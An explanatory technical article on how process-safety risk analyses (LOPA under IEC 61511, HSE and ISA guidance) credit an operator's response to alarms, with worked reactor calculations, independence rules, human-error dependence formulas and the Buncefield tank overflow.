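# Crediting operator response to alarms as a protection layer in process safety

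## Protection layers and how a risk analysis counts them

Plants that handle flammable or toxic material put several barriers between a fault and an accident. Some are mechanical, such as a relief valv​e that opens when the pressure gets too high. Others are automatic, such as a trip that closes a feed line. An operator may also act as a barrier by responding to an alarm in the control room, working out what has gone wrong and shutting a valve. Engineers who estimate the plant's risk must decide when they can count this response as a barrier and how much risk reduction to credit it with.

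Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes in its guidance for hazardous sites, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, that companies often claim operator response to alarms as a protection layer. How much credit a risk analysis gives that response can determine whether a plant must build an automatic safety system. The same question arises for robots that work largely on their own while a remote operator monitors them and intervenes when one raises an alert. A company that relies on this operator to prevent collisions or injuries also needs a way to decide how much credit to give the operator's response.

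The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in chemical works, refineries and similar process plants. The IEC published it in 2003 and revised it in 2016. Part 1 contains the requirements, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is the amended text of that part. Part 3 gives guidance on how much risk reduction a plant needs. One method it describes is layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the failure probability of each barrier meant to stop it from causing harm.

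Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recount that several chemical companies developed LOPA internally and published their first papers on it in 1997. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the textbook in 2001, with William Bridges and Arthur Dowell as principal authors. Some early standards for safety systems would have set a minimum grade of automatic protection for each consequence, with little regard for other barriers already in place. Some of LOPA's originators wanted to show that those barriers were already enough, so crediting barriers other than automatic trips was part of the method's purpose from the start.

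### The parts of a scenario

A LOPA covers one accident sequence at a time, with one cause and one consequence. Analysts usually get both from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a design and asks what could push pressure, flow or temperature away from the intended value. The cause, called the initiating event, is the fault or error that starts the sequence. Analysts express it as a frequency. For example, a pump that trips once in ten years has an initiating frequency of 0.1 a year.

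Protection layers stand between the initiating event and the accident. The 2003 text of Part 1, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". According to a note, human action may initiate the response. The accompanying diagram of typical layers places operator supervision in the everyday control of the plant, and process alarms with corrective action by the operator among the layers that prevent accidents, along with mechanical protection and automatic trips. The definition therefore allows a protection layer to include a person, but how much risk reduction to credit to that person is a separate question.

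A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands on average. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, or 10 in this example. Credit is the risk reduction that an analyst claims for a layer.

The PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, a rule that Bridges and colleagues have found the hardest for teams to learn. In their example, drawn from several companies' studies, a relief valve had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. The chance that somebody had left a block valve next to it closed, with a tag certifying that it was open, was between 0.01 and 0.04. Human error could therefore matter more than mechanical failure. The committee behind the 2015 CCPS guidelines decided that a relief valve with such block valves gets a PFD of 0.1 until the site either proves by independent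 audit that its error rate is below 0.005 or installs a more reliable way of keeping the path open. Human error should matter at least as much for an alarm, which works only through a person.

These analyses often involve two kinds of control equipment. The basic process control system (BPCS) handles ordinary control. It reads the instruments, moves the valves to keep the process where the operators want it, and usually displays the alarms. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Each job that an SIS does, such as cutting off steam at high pressure, is a safety instrumented function.

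IEC 61511 grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, SIL 1 means a PFD of at least 0.01 and below 0.1, which is a risk reduction of more than 10 and at most 100. Each further level is ten times stricter. SIL 4, the highest, reaches a risk reduction of 100,000, and under the standard plants should avoid needing it where they reasonably can. Part 1 limits the risk reduction factor of a BPCS that does not conform to the standard to below 10 when it serves as a protection layer, with a note that part of the same system may have caused the initiating event. Most alarms reach the operator through the BPCS, so this limit applies to them as well.

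### The formula and the tests

The calculation itself is short:

event frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The company compares the result, in events per year, with the frequency it tolerates for a consequence of that severity. If the result is too high, the guidance in Part 3 is to look for an inherently safer design first and to add an SIS only if that fails. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the calculated one gives the highest PFD the new function may have. For example, if a company tolerates 10⁻⁶ events per year and its existing layers leave 10⁻⁴, the function needs a PFD of 0.01 or lower.

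Bridges and colleagues describe the product as an order-of-magnitude estimate that is valid only if analysts follow the rules. The most important rule is that the barriers must fail independently, because the analysis multiplies their failure probabilities. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred if nothing links their failures. If a shared fault, such as a dead power supply, disables both in five demands out of a hundred, the pair fails at least that often, and the formula overstates the protection by a factor of five or more.

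An analyst therefore cannot multiply in every safeguard on the drawing. A layer has to qualify as an independent protection layer (IPL), a barrier that can stop the sequence by itself. The consultant Anton Frederickson reproduced an early version of the tests: Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, printed Annex F of the draft of Part 3 dated 24 November 2000, which the IEC had sent to national committees for comment and vote. The draft has these tests:

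- Specificity. The layer exists solely to prevent or soften one hazardous event, although several causes may lead to that event.
- Independence. The layer does not rely on the other layers against the same danger.
- Dependability. People can count on the layer to do its job, and its design deals with systematic faults as well as random breakdowns.
- Auditability. The design makes regular checks possible, and the site carries out proof tests and maintenance.
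- Size. The layer cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time.

The list does not rule out a human response. Auditability is probably the requirement that sites neglect most for human responses. In the experience of Bridges and colleagues, most companies recognise that they must inspect and test equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

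The minimum reduction required of an IPL changed between the draft and the first published edition. In the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), the British printing of that edition, the minimum is a hundredfold reduction. Taken literally, this would bar any alarm with a PFD of 0.1 from being an IPL. The same annex can still multiply an alarm's 0.1 into its worked example because its worksheet lists the alarm in a column for protection layers in general and only a relief valve in a separate column for IPLs. The tenfold minimum is easier to defend because it agrees with the availability figure given beside it: a layer that works nine times in ten reduces the frequency by a factor of ten.

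### The polymerisation reactor

Annex F of the draft applies this to a steel reactor that makes polymer in batches. Steam in a jacket heats the reactor, which connects to a column of fibre-reinforced plastic and then to a water-cooled condenser. If the cooling water stops, the pressure rises and the plastic column may rupture and release flammable vapour. A fire could then seriously injure or kill someone on site. The analysis team in the example enters six numbers.

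| Factor | Value | Grounds in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | 0.1 a year | One loss in 15 years, taken as one in 10 to be cautious |
| Process design | 0.1 | Explosion-proof electrical equipment, with a procedure that controls its replacement |
| Control loop in the BPCS | 0.1 | Shuts off the steam at high temperature; staff have never known it to fail |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | Low-flow alarm in a separate controller; operator always in the control room |
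| Restricted access | 0.1 | Sign-in for visitors; maintenance only during shutdown |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Large enough for the gas; annual tests with no plugging in 15 years |

The product is 10⁻⁷ a year, or one fire in ten million years. Without the alarm's 0.1, it is 10⁻⁶ a year. The team finds that 10⁻⁷ meets the company's criterion, though the draft does not state what the criterion is. If it were exactly 10⁻⁷, the plant would meet it only with credit for the operator's response, and would otherwise need another tenfold reduction. Although the criterion is met, the team also adds a safety instrumented function because it is cheap. The function uses a switch and a relay to close a valve in the steam line, and its PFD of 0.01 lowers the frequency to 10⁻⁹ a year.

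The grounds in the table vary in quality. The cooling water and the relief valve each have a 15-year record, although the valve's fifteen clean tests fall well short of proving a PFD of 0.01 (a valve that failed one time in ten would still pass all fifteen about one time in five). The alarm has no record, and the only reasons in the draft for its PFD of 0.1 are the separate controller and the constant presence of an operator in the control room. An operator who is present may still misread the alarm, or understand it but shut off the steam too late, and the draft has no figure for how fast the pressure rises once the water stops. The annex lists 0.1 as a typical value for operator response to alarms, so the team may have taken the number from there. Bridges and colleagues describe picking values from a list without validating them for the barrier in question as a major problem in the use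 of LOPA generally.

The final text, published by the British Standards Institution in 2003, keeps the draft's reactor, its figure of 0.1 and its reason for that figure. It adds only that the alarm has a separate input to the control system as well as a separate controller. Annex F of the second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), still contains a worked example with a clause on alarms. The scope of that edition includes a warning that the annexes are simplified illustrations, and that their methods may give non-conservative results (that is, make a plant look safer than it is) when users do not properly consider common causes or the independence of the layers.

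That warning applies to the reactor's second initiating event, a failure of the steam control loop, which also occurs 0.1 times a year. A broken loop cannot protect against its own failure, so the team removes the credit for the control loop and keeps the credit for the other layers. The resulting frequency is 10⁻⁶ a year, or 10⁻⁸ with the new safety function. Adding the frequencies for the two causes gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The team multiplies this by 0.5, the chance that the fire kills someone, to get a risk of death of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

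The annex keeps the operator's 0.1 in the second calculation without addressing whether the alarm would sound. The alarm in the example monitors cooling water flow, which continues when the steam loop fails, so a low-flow alarm would not be triggered. The drafters may have meant a different alarm, since the reactor also has a pressure transmitter with an alarm in the BPCS. But the new safety function appears to use the same transmitter, so a single instrument failure could disable both the alarm and the trip. If no alarm is credited for the second cause, the combined frequency rises about ninefold, to roughly 10⁻⁷ a year. Credit for an alarm applies to a particular cause and does not automatically extend to others in the worksheet.

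Two of the other factors, process design and restricted access, are also open to doubt. Process design represents the chance that the vapour ignites, and restricted access represents the chance that somebody is nearby. Analysts call such factors conditional modifiers, and neither stops the column from rupturing. Bridges and colleagues prefer to leave them out because values below 1 have proved wrong in actual catastrophes. They recommend an ignition probability of 1 whenever high pressure breaks the equipment, assuming that electrical fittings also break and supply the spark. That change alone would raise the reactor's first result from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ with the alarm credit still in place.

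They set presence to 1 if the operator must go to the area of the accident to respond to the alarm. The British Standards Institution text has a similar caution in its annex on another method, the risk graph, that analysts should allow for the extra people who come to investigate the symptoms. The reactor example does not specify whether the operator shuts the steam from the control room or by hand at the vessel. If it is by hand, the operator is next to the column just as the pressure peaks, and the team cannot claim both the alarm and the restricted access at full value. With ignition and presence both at 1, the frequency for loss of cooling water is a hundred times the draft's figure, and only the control loop, the relief valve and the operator remain to prevent that loss from leading to a fire.

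## What an alarm function consists of and which rules apply to it

The reactor worksheet has one row, with one number, for the alarm and the operator. That row covers a flow sensor, a display in the control room, the operator, and whatever the operator uses to shut off the steam. To judge the number, an analyst must first know whether the signal is an alarm, and then which rules apply to the equipment and the operator.

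The IEC has a separate standard on alarms in process plants, IEC 62682. Kemble's *Final element failure alarms* (2022) quotes its definition of an alarm: an audible or visible means of indicating to the operator an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The International Society of Automation (ISA), an American professional body, uses the same definition, which Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands repeat in an article for its blog. Kemble infers from the words "requiring a timely response" that an alarm is valid only if the operator has a defined response and enough time to complete it and let it take effect.

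### Signals and activities that fall outside the definition

A status message tells the operator that a pump has started or that a batch has moved to its next step. It requires no action, so it is not an alarm, even if the control system shows it in red and sounds a horn. The scope of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) excludes readings and event data other than alarm indications. Sites let such messages into their alarm lists, and *The Importance of Alarms for Functional Safety* (Ainscough-Gates, 2024) describes a clean-up step, called rationalisation, in which a team removes notifications that are not alarms.

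Acknowledging an alarm is not a response to it, because acknowledgement usually just silences the horn and doesn't stop the pressure from rising. The article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists acknowledgement among the interventions that may earn credit, along with adjusting a valve and starting a standby pump. Of these three, only the valve adjustment and the pump start belong on the list.

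Routine supervision and operator rounds are harder to distinguish from alarms because they can also prevent accidents. An operator who scans the trend displays may spot a drifting temperature, and one who walks through the plant every few hours may smell a leak. But the timing of these checks depends on the operator's habits or timetable, whereas an alarm alerts the operator when the process crosses a limit.

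Like an alarm function, an automatic trip has a sensor and a valve, but no person acts between them. HSE makes the same distinction, requiring an alarm function to include an operator response that is not automated. Many trips also display a message on the operator's screen. If the trip has worked, an operator who reads the message adds no protection, so the analyst should credit only the trip.

### The four parts of the chain

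Part 2 of IEC 61511 contains guidance on applying Part 1. Its 2003 edition, which India reprinted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), names four parts of an alarm function:

- the sensor that detects the hazardous condition
- the presentation of the alarm
- the human response
- the equipment that the operator uses to end the hazard

HSE has much the same list and adds the equipment that connects the parts. *Operator Actions Within a Safety Instrumented Function*, a paper from the American nuclear facility Savannah River Site, also counts the support systems, which on most plants would include electrical power and compressed air for the valves.

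The function fails if any part fails. If the failures are independent, its PFD is

PFD = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are the failure probabilities of the four parts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sensor fails on 2% of demands, the display on 1%, the operator on 5% and the valve on 3%. The PFD is then 0.106, a risk reduction factor of 9.4. The operator succeeds 19 times in 20, and the function still falls just short of 10. With an operator who never made a mistake, the same equipment would reach only 17.

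The credit therefore applies to the whole chain. An analyst who estimates a human error probability of 0.1 and enters 0.1 for the whole layer has assumed perfect equipment. With the equipment in the example, the correct figure would be 0.153, which is a risk reduction factor of 6.5. For the same reason, it is wrong to speak of a "SIL 1 operator". Under the guidance in Part 2, a safety integrity level target applies to a complete safety function, and a component has no level of its own outside that function.

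### The dividing line at a factor of 10

According to Part 2, a company that claims a risk reduction of more than 10 for an operator's response to an alarm must design the overall system, meaning the whole four-part chain including the human response, to IEC 61511-1. For a claim of up to 10, the system does not have to meet the standard. Under the guidance, the company should still support the claim with a documented description of the response, enough time for the operator to carry it out, and assurance that operators will be trained in it.

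The number comes from SIL 1, which starts just above a factor of 10. Part 2 explains a similar limit on BPCS failure rates. A company may not claim that a BPCS built outside the standard has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. A lower rate would fall in the range reserved for safety systems, and claiming it would place high confidence in equipment not built to their requirements.

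The 2003 text is inconsistent about a risk reduction factor of exactly 10, which corresponds to the usual PFD of 0.1. Its clause on alarms allows "up to a factor of 10", but a later clause on instrumented systems in general allows "less than 10". Read strictly, the later clause would exclude the most common claim. HSE and ISA's newer standard for such layers both treat a factor of exactly 10 as within the limit, which is the sensible reading.

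*Safety Related Alarm*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, sets two conditions for an alarm function credited at SIL 1 or higher: the design must meet the requirements for that level, and the average PFD of the whole function, including operator action, must be below 0.1. A note in the 2003 edition of Part 1, reproduced in *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component* (Derbyshire, 2023), requires the company to state the availability and reliability of the operator's action in the safety requirements specification, the document from which engineers design and validate the system. The company must also include them in the performance calculation. Part 2 adds an assessment by somebody independent of the project team before the hazard is present, and periodic checks that demands on the system come no more often than the design assumed.

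### The second edition and the newer American standard

The current edition draws the line in the same place. Under the scope of Part 1, as amended in IEC (2017), the standard applies only from SIL 1 upward and covers every part of the safety system from the sensor to the final element. It also calls for designs that take human factors into account, but places no direct requirements on the individual operator. The company and its designers must therefore show that the operator's part works. *Operators and Safety Instrumented Functions*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, confirms that both editions allow an operator to be part of a safety function.

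In the 2016 edition of Part 2, IEC moved the guidance from the body into an informative annex, because IEC's rules do not allow a purely informative standard. The advice on supporting an alarm claim is therefore explicitly guidance, and a company that ignores it does not breach Part 1 for that reason alone. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contains the 2016 editions of all three parts, with the 2017 amendment to Part 1. The parent standard, IEC 61508, will probably change first. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its third edition.

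Much has changed in the United States for protection layers below the line. For years companies had guidelines and books on these layers but no consensus standard. Kevin Klein of Chevron, who co-chaired the committee that wrote one, explains in Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* that each company managed these layers in its own way, so companies had trouble agreeing on expectations with contractors or showing that anyone was in control.

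The result is ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, which ISA published in late 2025 (ISA, 2025). It covers "low integrity protection layers", meaning instrumented layers with a claim of no more than 10 that the company does not intend to build as an SIS. For each layer, the company writes a specification with set points, response times, bypass arrangements, tests and display needs. It assesses the layer before start-up and after every modification, gives operators regular refresher training, and tracks how often and for how long people bypass the equipment. These requirements go far beyond the three supports in the 2003 guidance. Angela Summers, another co-chair, told the magazine that the committee deliberately avoided writing a second IEC 61511. Adoption is voluntary, though Klein expects investigators to use the standard as a benchmark after an accident.

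The scope text from ISA leaves alarm system management to a different standard, ISA-18.2. An American plant that claims a factor of 10 for an alarm would therefore seem to need both standards, ISA-18.2 for the alarm and the other for the protection layer that contains it.

ISA also warns in that text that a claim may not be obvious. Part 2 of IEC 61511 allows an alarm to reduce the demand rate on an SIS (how often the SIS must act), subject to limits on shared sensors and other common causes. Say a team believes pressure would reach the trip point once a year, but writes down once in ten years because the operator usually responds to an earlier alarm. The team has then credited the alarm with a factor of 10 without listing it in the worksheet. If the team later adds a row for the alarm, it counts the same response twice.

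### HSE's two classes and the highly managed alarm

Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divide alarm functions into two named categories. HSE applies these names only to alarm functions that companies credit with reducing the risk of a major accident.

| | Claim of up to 10 | Claim of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's name | Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Safety instrumented alarm function |
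| PFD | 0.1 or higher | Below 0.1 |
| Status | Low integrity instrumented safety function | Safety instrumented system |
| Good practice for the function | HSE's own guidance on low integrity functions | BS EN 61511, the British and European version of IEC 61511 |
| Alarm class | Highly managed | Highly managed |

The classes determine which rules a site should follow, but not what reliability figure to assign to the operator. HSE states that its guidance does not cover the reliability analysts should assign to a person performing a task, and warns that the methods for estimating it require expertise to apply.

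The last row of the table comes from alarm management. IEC 62682 requires sites to sort all their alarms into classes so that each class can have common rules. Alarms about product quality or equipment availability are normally general alarms. A highly managed alarm belongs to a class with stricter administration, and alarms critical to process safety or the protection of human life go into it. ISA-18.2 has the same arrangement and calls these safety alarms. (EEMUA's "safety related alarm" is narrower, because it covers only claims above 10.)

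Kemble lists the extra requirements that IEC 62682 sets for alarms in this class. The site must test the alarm before putting it into service and periodically afterwards, and record the set point, the method, the results and who did the work. Operators must receive documented training on the response before they take responsibility for the alarm. Shelving the alarm (hiding it temporarily) requires authorisation, and the site must record who gave it. If the alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the site must provide an interim alarm or procedure unless the hazard has gone. Some safety alarms may also need a display separate from the main screens. Kemble's list probably reflects the first edition of the standard, because he wrote in 2022 and IEC (2022) issued the second only in December of that year.

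None of this earns an alarm credit by itself, because an alarm can have complete test records and still sound too late for anybody to act. But the class produces much of the evidence an analyst needs to claim credit, and a site that has left a credited alarm among its general alarms will have trouble finding that evidence. Ainscough-Gates would go further for alarms with a safety integrity level. He thinks only system administrators should be able to silence, shelve or remove them, and that designers should use them sparingly and take the human out wherever they can.

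### A high reading with no alarm

Suppose a tank has a level gauge on the operator's screen but no alarm limit. The level rises above its normal range, and the operator notices and closes the inlet valve. The sensor, the operator and the valve are all present and no accident happens, but the function lacks its second part because nothing calls the operator's attention to the reading.

The Savannah River paper leaves some room for crediting such a case, because it refers to instruments that provide "the alarm or indication". A site might argue that its procedure requires the operator to read the gauge every hour. That sets a detection time, but often one that is too long. If the operator has to notice the rise within 20 minutes and it can start at any point in the hour, even perfect hourly readings would miss two-thirds of the demands, giving a risk reduction factor of 1.5. Hourly reading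 is supervision and belongs with the everyday control of the plant. Adding an alarm limit to the gauge would supply the missing part, although the site would still have to meet the other conditions for credit.

### A shutdown button pressed on an alarm

Here the operator responds to the alarm by pressing a button that shuts the plant down through the safety system. Specialists disagree about what to call this. Someone asked exida, a functional safety consultancy, about a button that an experienced operator presses to close two valves, either of which would be enough. The logic was rated for SIL 3 and the valves for SIL 2. exida answered that because a person starts the function, it is not an instrumented function and no SIL applies to it, although one can still set a reliability requirement and calculate a PFD.

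That does not fit easily with the note Derbyshire reproduces, which provides for human action as part of an SIS, or with HSE's view that the standard permits an operator there. Much of the disagreement depends on where the function begins. In exida's case it begins at the button, but if an alarm comes before the button, the function begins at a sensor and the person is a link in the middle. The second description fits the four-part chain better, and under it the analyst must also count the sensor and the display.

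The label makes little difference to the calculation. If the operator fails to press the button on one demand in ten, the function has a PFD of at least 0.1, however good the logic and the valves are. A team that claims a risk reduction factor of 100 because the valve is certified to SIL 2 has left out the operator, who is the least reliable part of the function. If an automatic trip closes the same valves, the team also has to ask whether the button counts as a separate layer.

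### An alarm about a fault in the safety system

An equipment malfunction can be grounds for an alarm under the IEC definition, so a fault in a safety system can qualify, but the alarm's usefulness depends on when it sounds.

The operator may learn of a fault in the safety system while the process is running normally, for example when a valve's actuator loses its air supply. The operator can then call for a repair, put a temporary measure in place or stop the plant. This response restores the safety system and helps it keep the PFD that the analysis has already credited, so an extra factor of 10 for the alarm would count the same protection twice.

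Kemble examines a later and more urgent alarm. The safety system has detected a dangerous condition and ordered a valve to close, but a switch on the valve shows that it has not closed within the set time. By then the process has passed the point at which the operator should have brought it under control, and the trip and the fault detection have used more of the remaining time. Kemble argues that the alarm is useless if too little time is left for any realistic action. If enough is left, the operator may be able to start a different shutdown or begin an evacuation sooner.

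A team could credit the different shutdown as a separate alarm function, with the valve switch as its sensor. This function would need a trustworthy switch and a way to stop the process that does not depend on the valve that has just failed. Kemble points out that a switch may indicate a closed valve while fluid still leaks through it, and that a trip usually sets off many other alarms, so operators could miss this one. Each such alarm would also be classed as highly managed and need the testing and training that class requires. Kemble does not recommend for or against these alarms in general, but thinks that sites will have to document their decision, since inspectors have begun to ask why a plant that already receives the valve signals does not use them.

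## Independence from the cause and from the other layers

An alarm function credited in the worksheet must be independent of the cause of the sequence and of the other credited layers. That cause must not also disable the alarm function, and the alarm function must not tend to fail when another credited layer does.

Conditional probabilities show where each requirement enters the calculation. Let I be the initiating event, with frequency f. Let A be a failure of the alarm function and B a failure of one other layer. The accident frequency is

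f × P(A | I) × P(B | I and A)

where P(A | I) is the chance that the alarm function fails once I has happened. Writing the alarm's ordinary PFD in place of P(A | I) assumes independence from the cause. Writing the other layer's ordinary PFD in place of P(B | I and A) assumes independence between the layers. An alarm may have only one of these properties. If it has its own sensor but the operator must close the same valve as the automatic trip, it can survive the cause and still fail with the trip whenever that valve sticks.

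### Parts that an alarm may share

The sensor is the most obvious part to check. The 2003 guidance reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a single level sensor that serves both the controller and a high-level trip. If the sensor reads low, the controller opens the inlet valve and the trip never detects the high level. An alarm on that sensor would stay silent too. The guidance therefore allows an alarm to reduce demands on an SIS only if the alarm's sensor is not part of the SIS and would not cause the demand by failing in the control loop.

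Separate sensors can still fail together. Two flow transmitters with separate connections to the same pipe may plug at the same time because the same fluid runs past both. Buying them from different manufacturers helps little if they connect to the process in the same way.

When the operator responds from a screen, both the alarm and the command to the valve pass through the control system. If its processor freezes, the operator may see old readings and be unable to move the valve. If two alarms share a display, one display failure can hide both. The valve also needs its own check, because an operator cannot stop a flow by closing a control valve that has stuck open. A loss of electrical power may stop a cooling pump and also black out the screen that should show the pump has stopped.

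If two layers share a weakness, the guidance gives preference to changing the design, such as by using different technology or physical separation. The alternative is to calculate the effect, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of failures lead to the accident. If a failure of the shared part also places a demand on the protection, the part's dangerous failure rate adds directly to the accident rate. For example, if the control loop and the only alarm both depend on a level sensor that fails dangerously 0.05 times a year, the alarm stops none of these failures from reaching the next layer, which faces 0.05 demands a year.

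### The limits in clauses 9.3 and 9.4

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a member of the ISA committee on safety systems since 1994, explained these clauses of the 2016 edition in a podcast recorded in January 2025. Clause 9.3.2 now clearly allows a BPCS protection layer a risk reduction factor of exactly 10. Clause 9.3.4 limits how many such layers one scenario may contain if the BPCS does not conform to the standard:

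- If the BPCS is the source of the initiating event, the analysis may credit one BPCS protection layer.
- If the cause lies elsewhere, it may credit two.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The BPCS controls the flow, displays a high-temperature alarm for the tubes, and can automatically cut the burners to a minimum flame when the flow is low. If a pump with its own switch in the field fails, the team may credit both the alarm response and the minimum-flame function. If the flow control loop fails, the team may credit only one, probably the alarm response, because the minimum-flame function usually reads the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

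Clause 9.3.5 adds that the layers must be separate enough from the initiating source and from each other that any sharing does not compromise the claimed risk reduction. A note states that a hot backup controller, which takes over when the main one fails, does not count as independent. It shares parts with the main controller, and an undetected fault never triggers the changeover. Marszal's rule of thumb is to share only the central processor and separate the sensors, input cards, output cards and final equipment.

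He defends the limit of two with fault trees, and an illustration shows why it works. Suppose the shared processor has a PFD of 0.001 and the separate parts of each layer have a PFD of 0.09. Each layer then has a PFD of about 0.091. Two layers fail together with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09² ≈ 0.0091

which is a risk reduction of 110. With three layers the result is 0.0017, a factor of about 580, although multiplying three separate PFDs would suggest 1,300. Two layers can therefore support a claim of 100, but a third does not bring the total to 1,000.

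That calculation covers failures between layers, but a shared processor is a bigger problem when it may have caused the event. If one in ten control-loop failures starts in the processor that also generates the alarm, an alarm function that would otherwise have a PFD of 0.1 fails on 19% of those demands. In the 2003 guidance's example, the protective loop avoids this problem because it has its own controller, transmitter and valve.

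Some practitioners are stricter than the clause. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, generally do not count an alarm displayed by the BPCS as an IPL if the BPCS already counts as one, though they allow an exception. For the fired heater, the team could normally credit either the alarm or the minimum flame, but not both, even after a pump failure.

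Under clause 9.4, the company must also assess whether failures common to several layers, or to a layer and the BPCS, are unlikely enough given the protection it needs. The assessment covers independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes, and it may be qualitative in most cases. Marszal's examples include a bypass switch that disables several devices. An inventory of sensors and processors could miss both that switch and the operator.

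### An operator whose error started the event

Suppose an operator opens the wrong valve and a tank begins to overfill. A high-level alarm sounds, and the same operator must respond. Bridges and colleagues give this response no credit because whatever caused the error may still be present when the alarm sounds. The causes they list are fatigue, illness, drugs or alcohol, distraction, overload, inexperience, faulty instructions and lack of knowledge.

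One objection is that a clear alarm gives the operator information that was missing when the error occurred. This has some force for a slip, but much less when the operator has misunderstood the situation. An operator who meant to open valve 3 but opened valve 4 may correct the mistake at once when an alarm names the tank that is filling. Someone who firmly believes that another tank is filling may dismiss the alarm as a faulty reading.

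A second operator provides more independence, because one person's fatigue or illness does not affect a colleague. But both may have learned the same faulty procedure, and the same plant upset may overload both. The second operator may also ask the first what is happening and accept a mistaken explanation. The second operator should count only if the alarm reaches them directly and they can check the reading and stop the process without relying on the first operator's account. A site with one person in the control room at night cannot claim credit for a second operator on that shift.

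### Two alarms and one operator

A tank often has a high alarm and a high-high alarm above it. An analyst who assigns 0.1 to each response and multiplies them gets 0.01. Even if the alarms have separate sensors and displays, that figure is too low if the same person has to answer both. An operator who has misdiagnosed the problem, left the room or stopped trusting the level readings is likely to miss both alarms for the same reason. Clause 9.3.4 limits sharing of the control system but leaves the common operator to the independence assessment, so it does not make the multiplication acceptable.

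Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann provided a way to estimate the effect in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the American nuclear regulator. They defined five levels of dependence between two tasks. If N is the error probability for the second task on its own, the formulas give its error probability after the first task has failed. With N = 0.1 for both tasks, the results are:

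| Dependence | Formula | Second failure, given the first | Both fail | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 44 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |

Each formula between the extremes is a weighted average of 1, meaning certain failure, and the second task's usual error probability. At high dependence, failure on the first task makes failure on the second certain half the time. Otherwise the second task keeps its usual error probability, here 0.1, so the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. At low dependence, the weight on certain failure is only one in twenty. The handbook's weights are round numbers based largely on judgement, so the second decimal place means little.

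The analyst has to choose the level of dependence based on how close the tasks are in time and place, how they are related, the stress involved and how similar the people are. Two alarms a few minutes apart about the same tank, on the same screen and for the same person, suggest high dependence or worse. At high dependence, the joint failure probability is 0.055, so the claim of 0.01 overstates the protection by a factor of 5.5. These figures also assume perfect equipment. Because LOPA works in factors of ten, the sensible entry for both alarms together is a single 0.1.

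The same formulas can be used to test the rule against crediting an operator who caused the event. At high dependence, the operator fails to correct the error 55% of the time, which gives a risk reduction factor of only 1.8, and it is reasonable to round that to no credit. At low dependence, the factor would be about 7, and the rule would discard real protection. A company that wants to claim some of that protection needs evidence that the particular alarm makes the operator's response largely independent of the original error. Showing that the alarm is loud and clear is probably not enough.

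### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly oversee major-hazard sites as the COMAH Competent Authority, published their account of the causes in *Buncefield* (2011), after the criminal trials.

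The tank had an automatic gauge that displayed the level in the control room. It also had a separate high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarms, that should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Petrol had been flowing into the tank since 18:50 the evening before. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and its display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. By 05:37 petrol was escaping through the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had spilled by the time of the explosion, just after 06:00.

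The gauge had three alarms: a user level that supervisors could set, a high level and a high-high level. All three used the same reading, which stuck below their limits. An analyst who credited each alarm with a PFD of 0.1 would have calculated a combined PFD of 0.001, but the true value in this sequence was 1. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to know when to act, so the lack of an alarm gave them no reason to intervene. They had no flow reading independent of the gauge for the pipeline that was filling the tank.

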